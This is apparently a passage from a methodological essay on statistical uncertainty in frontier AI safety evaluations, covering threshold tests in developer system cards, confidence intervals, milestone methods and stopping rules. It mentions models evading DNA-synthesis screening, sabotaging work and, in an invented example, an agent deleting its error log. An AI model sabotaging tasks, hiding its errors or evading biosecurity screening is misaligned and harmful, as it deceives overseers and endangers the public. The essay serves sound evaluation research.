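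The correlation between repeated runs of these problems isn't known. If it is 0.48, as Li and colleagues found for office tasks, the 450 runs would give about as much information as 85 independent runs. The standard error would be 1.7 points for a claim about these 45 problems and 5.4 points for a claim about similar problems. The broader claim is the relevant one, because Anthropic wants to know whether a model can reliably complete most tasks that would take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. Opus 4.5's shortfall of 3.3 points would then be about 0.6 standard errors. The score shows that the model is close to the threshold, but not whether it is above or below it.

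The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had almost the same result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports an average of 21.24 solved problems, below the threshold of 22.5. Ten complete trials could only give an average in tenths, such as 21.2 or 21.3. Anthropic says elsewhere in the card that it ran 30 trials of every evaluation in this area, but the closest averages that 30 complete trials could give are 21.23 and 21.27. Some runs were presumably incomplete or left out, so the denominator is unclear.

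Neither card's text gives an interval or error rate for this score. A wrong verdict would probably have had little effect for either model, because both were already under AI Safety Level 3, the protections that Anthropic aimed to have in place by the time a model reached this threshold.

### Ten pathogens and three bars

Anthropic also tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. The test covers ten pathogens, and the threshold has changed between models.

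To meet the threshold, Opus 4.5 had to produce, for at least one pathogen, a workable design that evaded multiple screening methods. No model produced a design that both assembled correctly and evaded screening, so the result was 0 in 10.

In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced this with two bars. A model reaches the "low-concern" bar if its workable designs evade at least one screening method for all ten pathogens. It reaches the "high-concern" bar if it can evade every method for at least one pathogen. Opus 4.6 reached neither bar.

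Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, keeps both thresholds. Opus 5 made workable designs that evaded at least one method for seven of the ten pathogens, which fell short of the low-concern threshold.

"At least one in ten" and "all ten" are the lowest and highest thresholds a ten-case test can have, apart from zero. The table gives the chance of meeting each one, assuming that the model is equally likely to succeed with every pathogen and that the results are independent.

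| True success rate | At least one in ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 10.7% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 34.9% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 59.9% |

An "at least one" threshold can detect a low success rate, but a model that succeeds with one pathogen in ten on average can still miss it. Opus 4.5 succeeded with 0 in 10, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 25.9% on its true success rate. A model needs a true rate of about 93% to meet an "all ten" threshold even half the time, so missing it doesn't mean that the model's success rate is low. Opus 5 succeeded with 7 in 10, which gives a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 35% to 93%.

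These intervals treat the ten pathogens as a fair sample of a wider group.

A model could also miss the low-concern bar and still meet the high-concern one, for example by evading every screening method for one pathogen and failing completely on the other nine. In the text on Opus 5, Anthropic gives a verdict only on the low-concern bar. The figure of seven pathogens doesn't show whether any design evaded several methods, as the bar for Opus 4.5 required. Anthropic adds that it isn't confident that differences between models on this test carry over to real attempts to evade screening.

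### Narrow crossings and near misses

Several other scores in the cards fall very close to a bar.

| Test | Model | Score | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks | Opus 4.5 | 0.604 | 0.6 |
| AI research tasks | Opus 4.6 | 0.6124 | 0.6 |
| Virology task 1 | Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| Virology task 1 | Opus 5 | 0.802 | 0.8 |
| Virology trial with experts | Opus 4.5 | 1.97 times the control group's score | More than 2 times |

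The AI research score is a weighted average over tasks that allow partial success. Anthropic set the threshold where it could be confident that a model scoring lower cannot replace an entry-level researcher. A score 0.004 above the threshold would be statistically significant in a one-sided test only if the standard error were below 0.0024. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3, this would take about 15,000 equally weighted tasks. The suite covers a handful of research areas and certainly has far fewer tasks.

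Anthropic accepted that Opus 4.5 had crossed this bar and looked at other evidence, which is the cautious response. But under the same rule, a score of 0.596 would have counted as evidence that the model lacked the ability, even though that score would have been just as uncertain.

On the first virology task, a score below 50% rules out the capability of concern and a score above 80% indicates it. A score in between means more tests are needed. This middle range resembles the undecided range between two confidence bounds, except that its limits don't depend on the amount of data. Anthropic described Opus 4.6's score of 0.79 as "at" the 0.8 threshold, so it evidently doesn't apply the threshold to the last decimal place.

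The virology scores are also labelled "max of 5", which suggests the best of five attempts. Taking the best attempt raises the score, and raises it more when attempts vary more. If single attempts average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and follow a normal distribution, the best of five averages 0.82. A model can then reach the 0.8 threshold even though most of its attempts score below it.

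In the trial with experts, PhD-level participants wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, with or without the model. Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that would each count as an important signal: an average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the group with the model. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, or 1.97 times the control group, and made 5.8 critical failures.

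An average score 0.01 higher would have brought the ratio to 2. In the later card, Anthropic gives the score for participants with Opus 4.5 as 0.61 instead of 0.668, and their critical failures as 5.6. The change in the score is nearly six times the 0.01 by which the trial missed the threshold. It presumably comes from regrading, and a confidence interval based on the number of participants wouldn't include that kind of uncertainty.

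After consulting experts, Anthropic also lowered the critical-failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 for Opus 4.6, which made it harder for a model to reach. Participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the model missed both the old threshold and the new one.

### The intervals that developers do publish

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card shows 95% intervals for scores related to the model's welfare, which are based on about 1,800 test conversations per model. Its text on the threshold tests, which have far fewer cases, gives no intervals.

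Anthropic's capability index combines many benchmarks into a single number. The Opus 5 card reports a score of 162.1 for Opus 5, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Anthropic rightly calls this statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic uses the index to help judge whether AI progress is accelerating, but there is no threshold for the score itself.

This interval is probably too narrow, unless Anthropic rescaled the resampling results behind it. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. These subsets overlap heavily, so their results vary less than results from fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the variance between 80% subsets is only 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of the average's true variance, so without rescaling the interval would be half as wide as it should be. The index isn't a simple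 average, so the factor may differ.

Google DeepMind gives bootstrap intervals for Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. It ran each task 24 times, drew samples of 16 runs and took the best score in each sample. The 95% interval comes from the percentiles of those best scores.

The upper end of such an interval, the 97.5th percentile, is always the best score among the 24 runs, because a resample of 16, drawn with replacement, includes that run 49% of the time. The lower end is the fifth-best score. A claim that the model is below a threshold depends on the upper end, which here is only the best result so far and doesn't measure how much better another 16 runs might do.

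Google DeepMind reports that the overall RE-Bench score was "substantially below the alert threshold", but doesn't give the threshold. If the gap is large, a better interval wouldn't change the conclusion. Readers can't check how large the gap is without knowing the threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which took effect after that report, is no more specific. Its account of risk assessment contains no numerical bar, interval or error rate. Alert thresholds may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and other information, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

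### Does an early warning need an error rate?

Developers have a reasonable defence for publishing so few intervals. They set alert thresholds below the level they consider dangerous, so a model should cross one while there is still time to act. Google DeepMind (2024) said it would run its "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level. Anthropic treats most of its tests as "rule-out" evaluations, for which crossing the threshold means only that the test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then decide based on all the evidence.

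A large enough buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous level can replace a confidence bound. Suppose a true rate of 80% is dangerous and any score above 50% triggers the alert. With ten cases, a model with a true rate of 80% would fail to trigger it only 3.3% of the time. The buffer already allows for sampling error, so evaluators wouldn't need to compute an interval for each model.

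But if the dangerous level is 60%, the same alert would miss a model at that level 36.7% of the time, or 8.6% of the time with 45 cases. The defence therefore depends on the size of the buffer relative to the standard error, and critics can fairly object that developers publish neither.

The size of the buffer may be impossible to state, because a threshold such as "able to replace an entry-level researcher" doesn't naturally correspond to a particular number of solved coding problems. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that "the margin to the threshold is unclear", referring to the capability itself as well as to test scores. An interval around the score wouldn't have made the margin clear, but it would have shown how much of the doubt came from the small number of tasks. That helps in deciding whether to build more tasks or look for a different kind of evidence.

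The consequences of an error also depend on which side of the bar the score falls. If a model crosses a rule-out bar by luck, the developer spends extra time scrutinizing it, but if a dangerous model falls just short by luck, the developer may not investigate further. Error rates therefore matter most for scores just below a bar, such as 21 in 45, and much less for scores above it, such as 0.604.

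Expert judgement can catch a benchmark's errors, but it may also rest on small samples. Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff who used Opus 4.5 heavily, and none thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research job. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible.

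Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers. Some of their other replies had seemed inconsistent with those answers. All five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the published result is 0 of 16. The corrections may well be right, but the card describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven, so the process could only lower the count. The change from 5 in 16 to 0 in 16 is larger than most of the gaps between test scores and bars in the card.

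By July 2026, no score on the older AI research tasks would have changed Anthropic's verdict on whether Opus 5 met the threshold. The model exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of those tasks, and Anthropic stopped relying on them. It relied mainly on its own extensive use of the model, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, and on measures of whether AI was doubling the pace of the company's progress.

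### Many checkpoints and many bars

Every additional test gives a model another chance to cross a bar by luck. Anthropic tested multiple snapshots of Opus 4.5 (versions saved during training), some of them without safety training, and counted the highest score that any snapshot achieved. Suppose five snapshots all have a true rate of 40% on a test with 45 cases. Each has an 8.6% chance of scoring above 50%, and the chance that at least one does so is

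1 − (1 − 0.086)⁵ = 36%

if the results are independent. The real figure would be lower if the snapshots attempt the same tasks, because some of the luck lies in the choice of tasks and all the snapshots share it.

Repeated attempts have the same effect when the best one counts, as with Gemini 3 Pro's hacking challenges. Opus 4.6 met the threshold on one version of a forecasting task in only one of its trials, with an error of 5.76 against a limit of 5.8. Counting the best attempt is sensible for a rule-out test, since one success shows that the model can do the task at least occasionally.

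When a threshold depends on several results, the rule for combining them also matters. Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on three of four biology benchmarks, but the threshold required all four. If results were independent, a model exactly at the human level, with even odds of beating each baseline, would have about a 6% chance of beating all four and a 94% chance of beating at least one. In the virology trial, either of two results was enough.

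The standard remedy for false crossings is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five snapshots, a permitted rate of 5% becomes 1% per test. On a ten-case test with a bar of 50%, a snapshot must then pass all ten cases to show that it is above the bar, because a model exactly at the bar passes nine or more 1.07% of the time. For a snapshot with a true pass rate of 80%, this stricter requirement lowers the chance of detecting the crossing from 37.6% to 10.7%.

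A claim that every snapshot is below the threshold needs no such correction if each snapshot's upper bound must be below it. If one snapshot is actually over the threshold, the developer can give a false all-clear only if that snapshot's test is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, requiring every snapshot to pass causes more false alarms. With 45 independent cases, a single snapshot with a true rate of 30% passes this test 84% of the time. Five such snapshots all pass only 41% of the time if their results are independent.

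Testing continues after release and with each new version. Google looks for new capabilities in checkpoints after each round of post-training and may run lighter versions of its early-warning tests on them. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may update the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too low. But if the model reached the threshold by luck and Google raises it in response, a later model with a real increase in capability will have to score higher to trigger an alert.

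## What can be done when more cases are too costly?

Gemini 3 Pro failed 13 hard hacking challenges, but ruling out a 10% success rate would have taken 29 failures. An evaluator can calculate that number before the first run. If running enough cases is too expensive, the evaluator can still plan how to use the available cases, get more information from each run, use information from other tasks, or stop early under a rule fixed in advance.

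### Start from the rate that matters

Planning starts with the smallest rate that would change a decision. If a developer would hold back a model that sabotages its work in 3% of runs, the test has to be able to exclude 3%. (Comparisons between two models start from the smallest difference that matters instead.)

The zero-event formula then gives the number of clean cases needed. A plan can also tolerate one event, which takes more cases. With one event allowed, the number of cases n has to satisfy

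(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

where p is the rate to exclude. The left side is the chance of seeing at most one event if the true rate is p. The table uses one-sided 95% bounds and independent cases.

| Rate to exclude | Cases needed, no events | Cases needed, one event allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The no-event plan is cheaper, but it fails many models well below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.3%, a tenth of the 3% limit, has only a 74% chance of completing 99 runs without an event. It has a 92% chance of completing 157 runs with at most one event. At $168 per run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range, the extra 58 runs would cost about $9,700.

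If the claim is about similar tasks in general, repeated runs add less. With the correlation of 0.48 from Li and colleagues' office tasks, two runs on each of 74 tasks are equivalent to 100 independent cases.

### Credit for unfinished runs

Partial credit distinguishes a run that stalls at the last step from one that stalls at the first, while a pass/fail score counts both as failures. On AISI's 32-step range, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If each model had ten runs and the number of steps had a standard deviation of 6 between runs, a t-test on the averages would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.04. Comparing 3 finishes in 10 runs with none in 10 gives a p-value of 0.21.

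The extra precision is in the average number of steps, though, not in the rate of completed attacks. Suppose one model stalls at step 22 in every run, and another finishes half its runs and stalls at step 12 in the rest. Both average 22 steps, but only the second ever completes the attack. If the danger lies in a completed attack, the average number of steps is only indirect evidence of it.

Milestones offer a way back from partial progress to the completion rate. The evaluator divides a task into stages that the agent must pass in order, starts the agent at the beginning of each stage as if it had passed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

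P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 after stage 1) × …

An agent that passes each of a task's two stages 5% of the time completes the whole task 0.25% of the time. In 100 full runs, it has a 78% chance of never succeeding, and only about five runs will reach the second stage. Running each stage separately 100 times costs roughly the same, because each stage is only part of the task, and it reduces the standard error of the estimated completion rate from 0.50 percentage points to 0.16.

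### Forty short runs and a bound of one in 2,700

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used this idea to estimate low success probabilities. They ran the whole task first and turned to milestones if the agent never succeeded. If the agent also made no progress on a milestone, a human expert helped it. At each step the agent proposed several actions, and the expert picked the first one that seemed promising. An action further down the list counted as more "bits" of help, and each bit halved the estimated probability of success.

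*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the result for "Implement paper", a four-milestone task in a test of whether models could spread by themselves. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. With a flat prior for each milestone, Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task in one trial below one in 2,700 (a one-sided 97.5% credible bound). With complete runs and a flat prior, it would take about 10,000 failures in a row to get the same bound, so the forty short runs appear to be as informative as thousands of long ones.

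Most of that gain comes from the assumption that the agent must pass all four milestones in order. The bound also depends on the prepared starting points resembling the situations an agent would reach by itself.

Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested these assumptions on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly, such as following clues through a series of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones. They ran every full task and every milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o and the rest with GPT-3.5. The milestone method did well on nine of the ten tasks when a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. On the tenth, the agent succeeded in 1% of full runs, but the method's upper bound was 0.3%. Restarting the second stage from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%, which was too high.

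In practice, only the final result usually matters. When Højmark and colleagues counted any run with the right final answer, the success rate exceeded the method's 97.5% upper bound on seven of the ten tasks. Two of the seven exceeded it by less than two percentage points, which could easily be sampling error in 100 runs, but others exceeded it by much more. In the folder task, the agent got the right answer in 79% of runs, while the milestone estimate was 39% and its upper bound 48%. Agents often found routes that skipped a milestone, and the method does not count those routes.

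The expert method did much worse. Each step adds one bit, which halves the estimated success rate, even if the expert always picks the agent's first suggestion. In the simplest task, the agent had to keep doubling a number through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method halved its estimate eight times, to 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues proposed instead counting the share of suggested actions that make progress. This gave 98% for the doubling task, but only 24% for a task that the agent completed in order 58% of the time.

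They concluded that only full runs were reliable enough for critical decisions, though they still saw a use for milestones in the few tasks with essentially one route to the goal. The success rates in their experiments ranged from 1% to 96%, so they didn't test the method on events as rare as one in 2,700. The models are old now, but the bias comes from the method, and more capable agents can probably find more ways around a milestone.

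Even a sound bound for one trial is a poor guide to what an attacker who can keep trying might achieve. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent can make while its chance of completing the task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The agent can make at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't improve with practice, which the test can't check.

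### Borrowing information from other tasks

A hierarchical Bayesian model combines results from several tasks by assuming that their pass rates come from a common distribution. Bowyer and colleagues' model for clustered questions is one of the smallest. For T tasks with m runs each:

θ ~ Beta(1, 1)

pₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

yₜ ~ Binomial(m, pₜ)

The symbol "~" means "is drawn from". The average pass rate across all tasks of this kind, θ, has a flat prior. Each task t has its own pass rate pₜ, scattered around θ, and yₜ is the number of passes in its m runs. The larger d is, the more alike the tasks' pass rates are. The within-task correlation is 1/(d + 1).

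If θ and d are known, the model's estimate for a single task is

(dθ + yₜ) / (d + m)

With an average of 60% and d = 4, a task with no passes in two runs gets an estimate of 40%, because two runs are weak evidence that it is unusually hard. After 20 runs without a pass, the estimate is 10%. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage or partial pooling, and it stabilises estimates for tasks with few runs.

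Estimating θ itself from a handful of tasks is harder because the answer depends on d. Suppose an evaluator runs five sabotage scenarios ten times each and sees no sabotage in any of the 50 runs. The table gives the one-sided 95% credible bound on the average sabotage rate in scenarios of this kind, for four fixed values of d.

| d | Correlation within a scenario | Upper bound on the average rate |
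|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 5.7% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 39.3% |

The data are the same in every row. Fifty clean runs can't show how much the sabotage rate varies between scenarios, because all five scenarios gave the same result. The rate may be low everywhere, or high in some scenarios that the evaluator didn't build.

A full analysis gives d a prior too, but the upper bound then depends on which prior is chosen, even among priors that look harmless. Bowyer and colleagues used an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which gives a bound of about 28% here. A mean of 10 lowers it to about 17%.

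The mean of 10 follows *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents AISI's software for this kind of analysis and uses the same prior for the equivalent quantity in a model of GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. That model also lets tasks differ in a second way, so its bounds would not be exactly the same. It was fitted to 11,650 results, enough for the data to influence the estimates far more than the prior did. Most tasks were either always passed or always failed by the AI models, and a statistical model that allowed for this fitted the data better than one that didn't.

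Luettgau and colleagues recommend their approach especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the prior matters most. In another of their examples, the prior for the spread between subject areas has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, and a shift of that size moves a 50% pass rate to 52.5%. The model they tested scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and with over 1,200 questions in each area, the data easily outweighed the prior. Five scenarios with ten runs each could not outweigh it, so the same prior would make the scenarios look nearly identical and the interval far too narrow.

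They defend priors because an analyst has to write them down, so others can criticise them, and they advise simulating data from the prior to check whether the data look plausible. Both are good reasons to use priors openly, but the reader also needs to see how the result changes under another reasonable prior. The best source for d is probably earlier data on similar tasks. For example, Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.48 corresponds to a d of about 1.1.

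Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models help when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with three simpler methods, including the cluster bootstrap. The hierarchical model's estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning to an agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. But this stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior can also make wrong estimates stable.

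The US standards institute NIST also recommends models of this family. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 guidance, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions tested ("benchmark accuracy") from accuracy on similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and plotted intervals for one of them. On that benchmark, the mixed model (a regression with a separate difficulty for each question) gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. NIST notes that this precision requires extra assumptions, although the model offers some ways to check them. Five scenarios provide very little data for those checks.

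*HiBayES* (Luettgau et al.) advises treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky for small benchmarks. Suppose one model passes 5 of 10 cases and another passes 60 of 100. The second interval, about 50% to 69%, lies inside the first, about 23% to 77%. Yet by Newcombe's method, the second model could be anywhere from 18 percentage points worse to 38 points better. The models count as equivalent under this rule only because the first was tested on just 10 cases.

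### Stopping early

Stopping an evaluation when the results look good, or adding runs when they don't, changes the error rate. Evaluators often watch results as they come in, which makes both tempting.

Suppose an evaluator plans to exclude a rate of 3% with 99 clean runs, but one incident occurs. The evaluator sees in the table that 157 runs would be enough with one incident, and runs 58 more. If those are clean, the ordinary one-sided 95% bound is just below 3%. But a model with a true rate of exactly 3% can now pass in two ways. It produces 99 clean runs 4.9% of the time, and one incident in 99 runs followed by 58 clean ones another 2.6% of the time, so the real error rate is 7.5% instead of the intended 5%.

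If the evaluator would also accept two incidents in 208 runs, the error rate rises to 9.3%. With no limit on extensions, a model exactly at 3% would be certain to pass eventually. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the same warning about their zero-event certificates, noting that a rule that can also accept a model after an incident needs its own calibration.

Fixing the rule in advance makes that calibration possible. For a 3% limit, this one works:

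1. Do 120 runs. If there are no incidents, conclude that the rate is below 3%.
2. If there is exactly one incident, do 46 more runs. Conclude that the rate is below 3% only if all 46 are clean.
3. Stop at the second incident, whenever it happens, and draw no such conclusion.

A model with a true rate of exactly 3% passes at the first stage 2.6% of the time and at the second 2.4% of the time, which keeps the total just under 5%. Allowing a second chance raises the number of clean runs needed to pass at the first stage from 99 to 120.

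The two-stage rule still saves runs compared with the fixed plan of 157. A model with a true incident rate of 0.3% passes either plan 92% of the time, but it needs about 129 runs on average under the two-stage rule and 152 under the fixed plan, if the fixed plan also stops at the second incident.

A sequential rule can also be based on precision. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding samples until the credible intervals reach a width chosen in advance. In simulations and on mathematics competition problems, its method ranked models more stably and needed far fewer samples than Pass@k, a score based on whether any of k attempts succeeds. Stopping at a chosen width is safer than stopping at a good result, because the evaluator isn't waiting for a particular outcome.

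For safety claims about rare dangers, however, the interval's upper limit is a better target than its width. With a flat prior and a target width of 30 percentage points, the evaluator would need about 40 runs if half of them show the behaviour, but only ten if none do. The interval after those ten runs still reaches 28.5%, so the behaviour could be rare or fairly common.

A Bayesian interval doesn't depend on why the evaluator stopped testing, provided the prior and the statistical model are right. This is an advantage, but the interval doesn't keep the rate of false passes at 5% for an AI model exactly at the threshold. A developer who promises that error rate still has to account for the stopping rule.

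### What a reader needs to recompute the interval

Much of this can be reported without running more cases. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) tested three models on a security task with 18 runs each. Two models completed every run and GPT-4o completed 61%. The paper gives a 95% Wilson interval of 20% to 61% for GPT-4o's failure rate. A 61% completion rate over 18 runs means 7 failures, and the Wilson formula gives the same interval for that count. Readers can also go beyond the paper's analysis by using Fisher's test to compare GPT-4o with either of the other models. If the runs are independent, the two-sided p-value is 0.008, which supports the paper's view that the gap is real although its size is uncertain.

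A percentage without a run count, like AISI's 29.2% for out-of-scope attacks, allows none of this. A report should give:

- the raw counts, for each task where possible, because paired comparisons need them
- the rule for the denominator, with the number of excluded and inconclusive runs
- the number of tasks and the number of runs per task, separately
- the interval method, its level, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and any prior
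- the threshold and the stopping rule, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them

For the invented agent that deletes its error log, two or three sentences are enough to report the result: "The agent came across the log in 40 of 500 runs of one task. Ten of those 40 runs crashed before a verdict, and the agent deleted the log in 3 of the other 30 (two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval 2.1% to 26.5%). We fixed the number of runs and a limit of 20% before testing." Readers can see from this that the result doesn't show the rate is under the limit, and they can redo the calculation with the crashed runs counted as deletions.

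Reports should be equally open about scoring done by a language model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that evaluators commonly run statistics on a judge's scores without correcting for its errors. If people have checked a sample of the verdicts, the report should give the numbers checked and overturned, as Alt did for the robot tasks. The 2026 paper leaves open whether users would ignore uncertainty in their decisions even if the statistics were sound.
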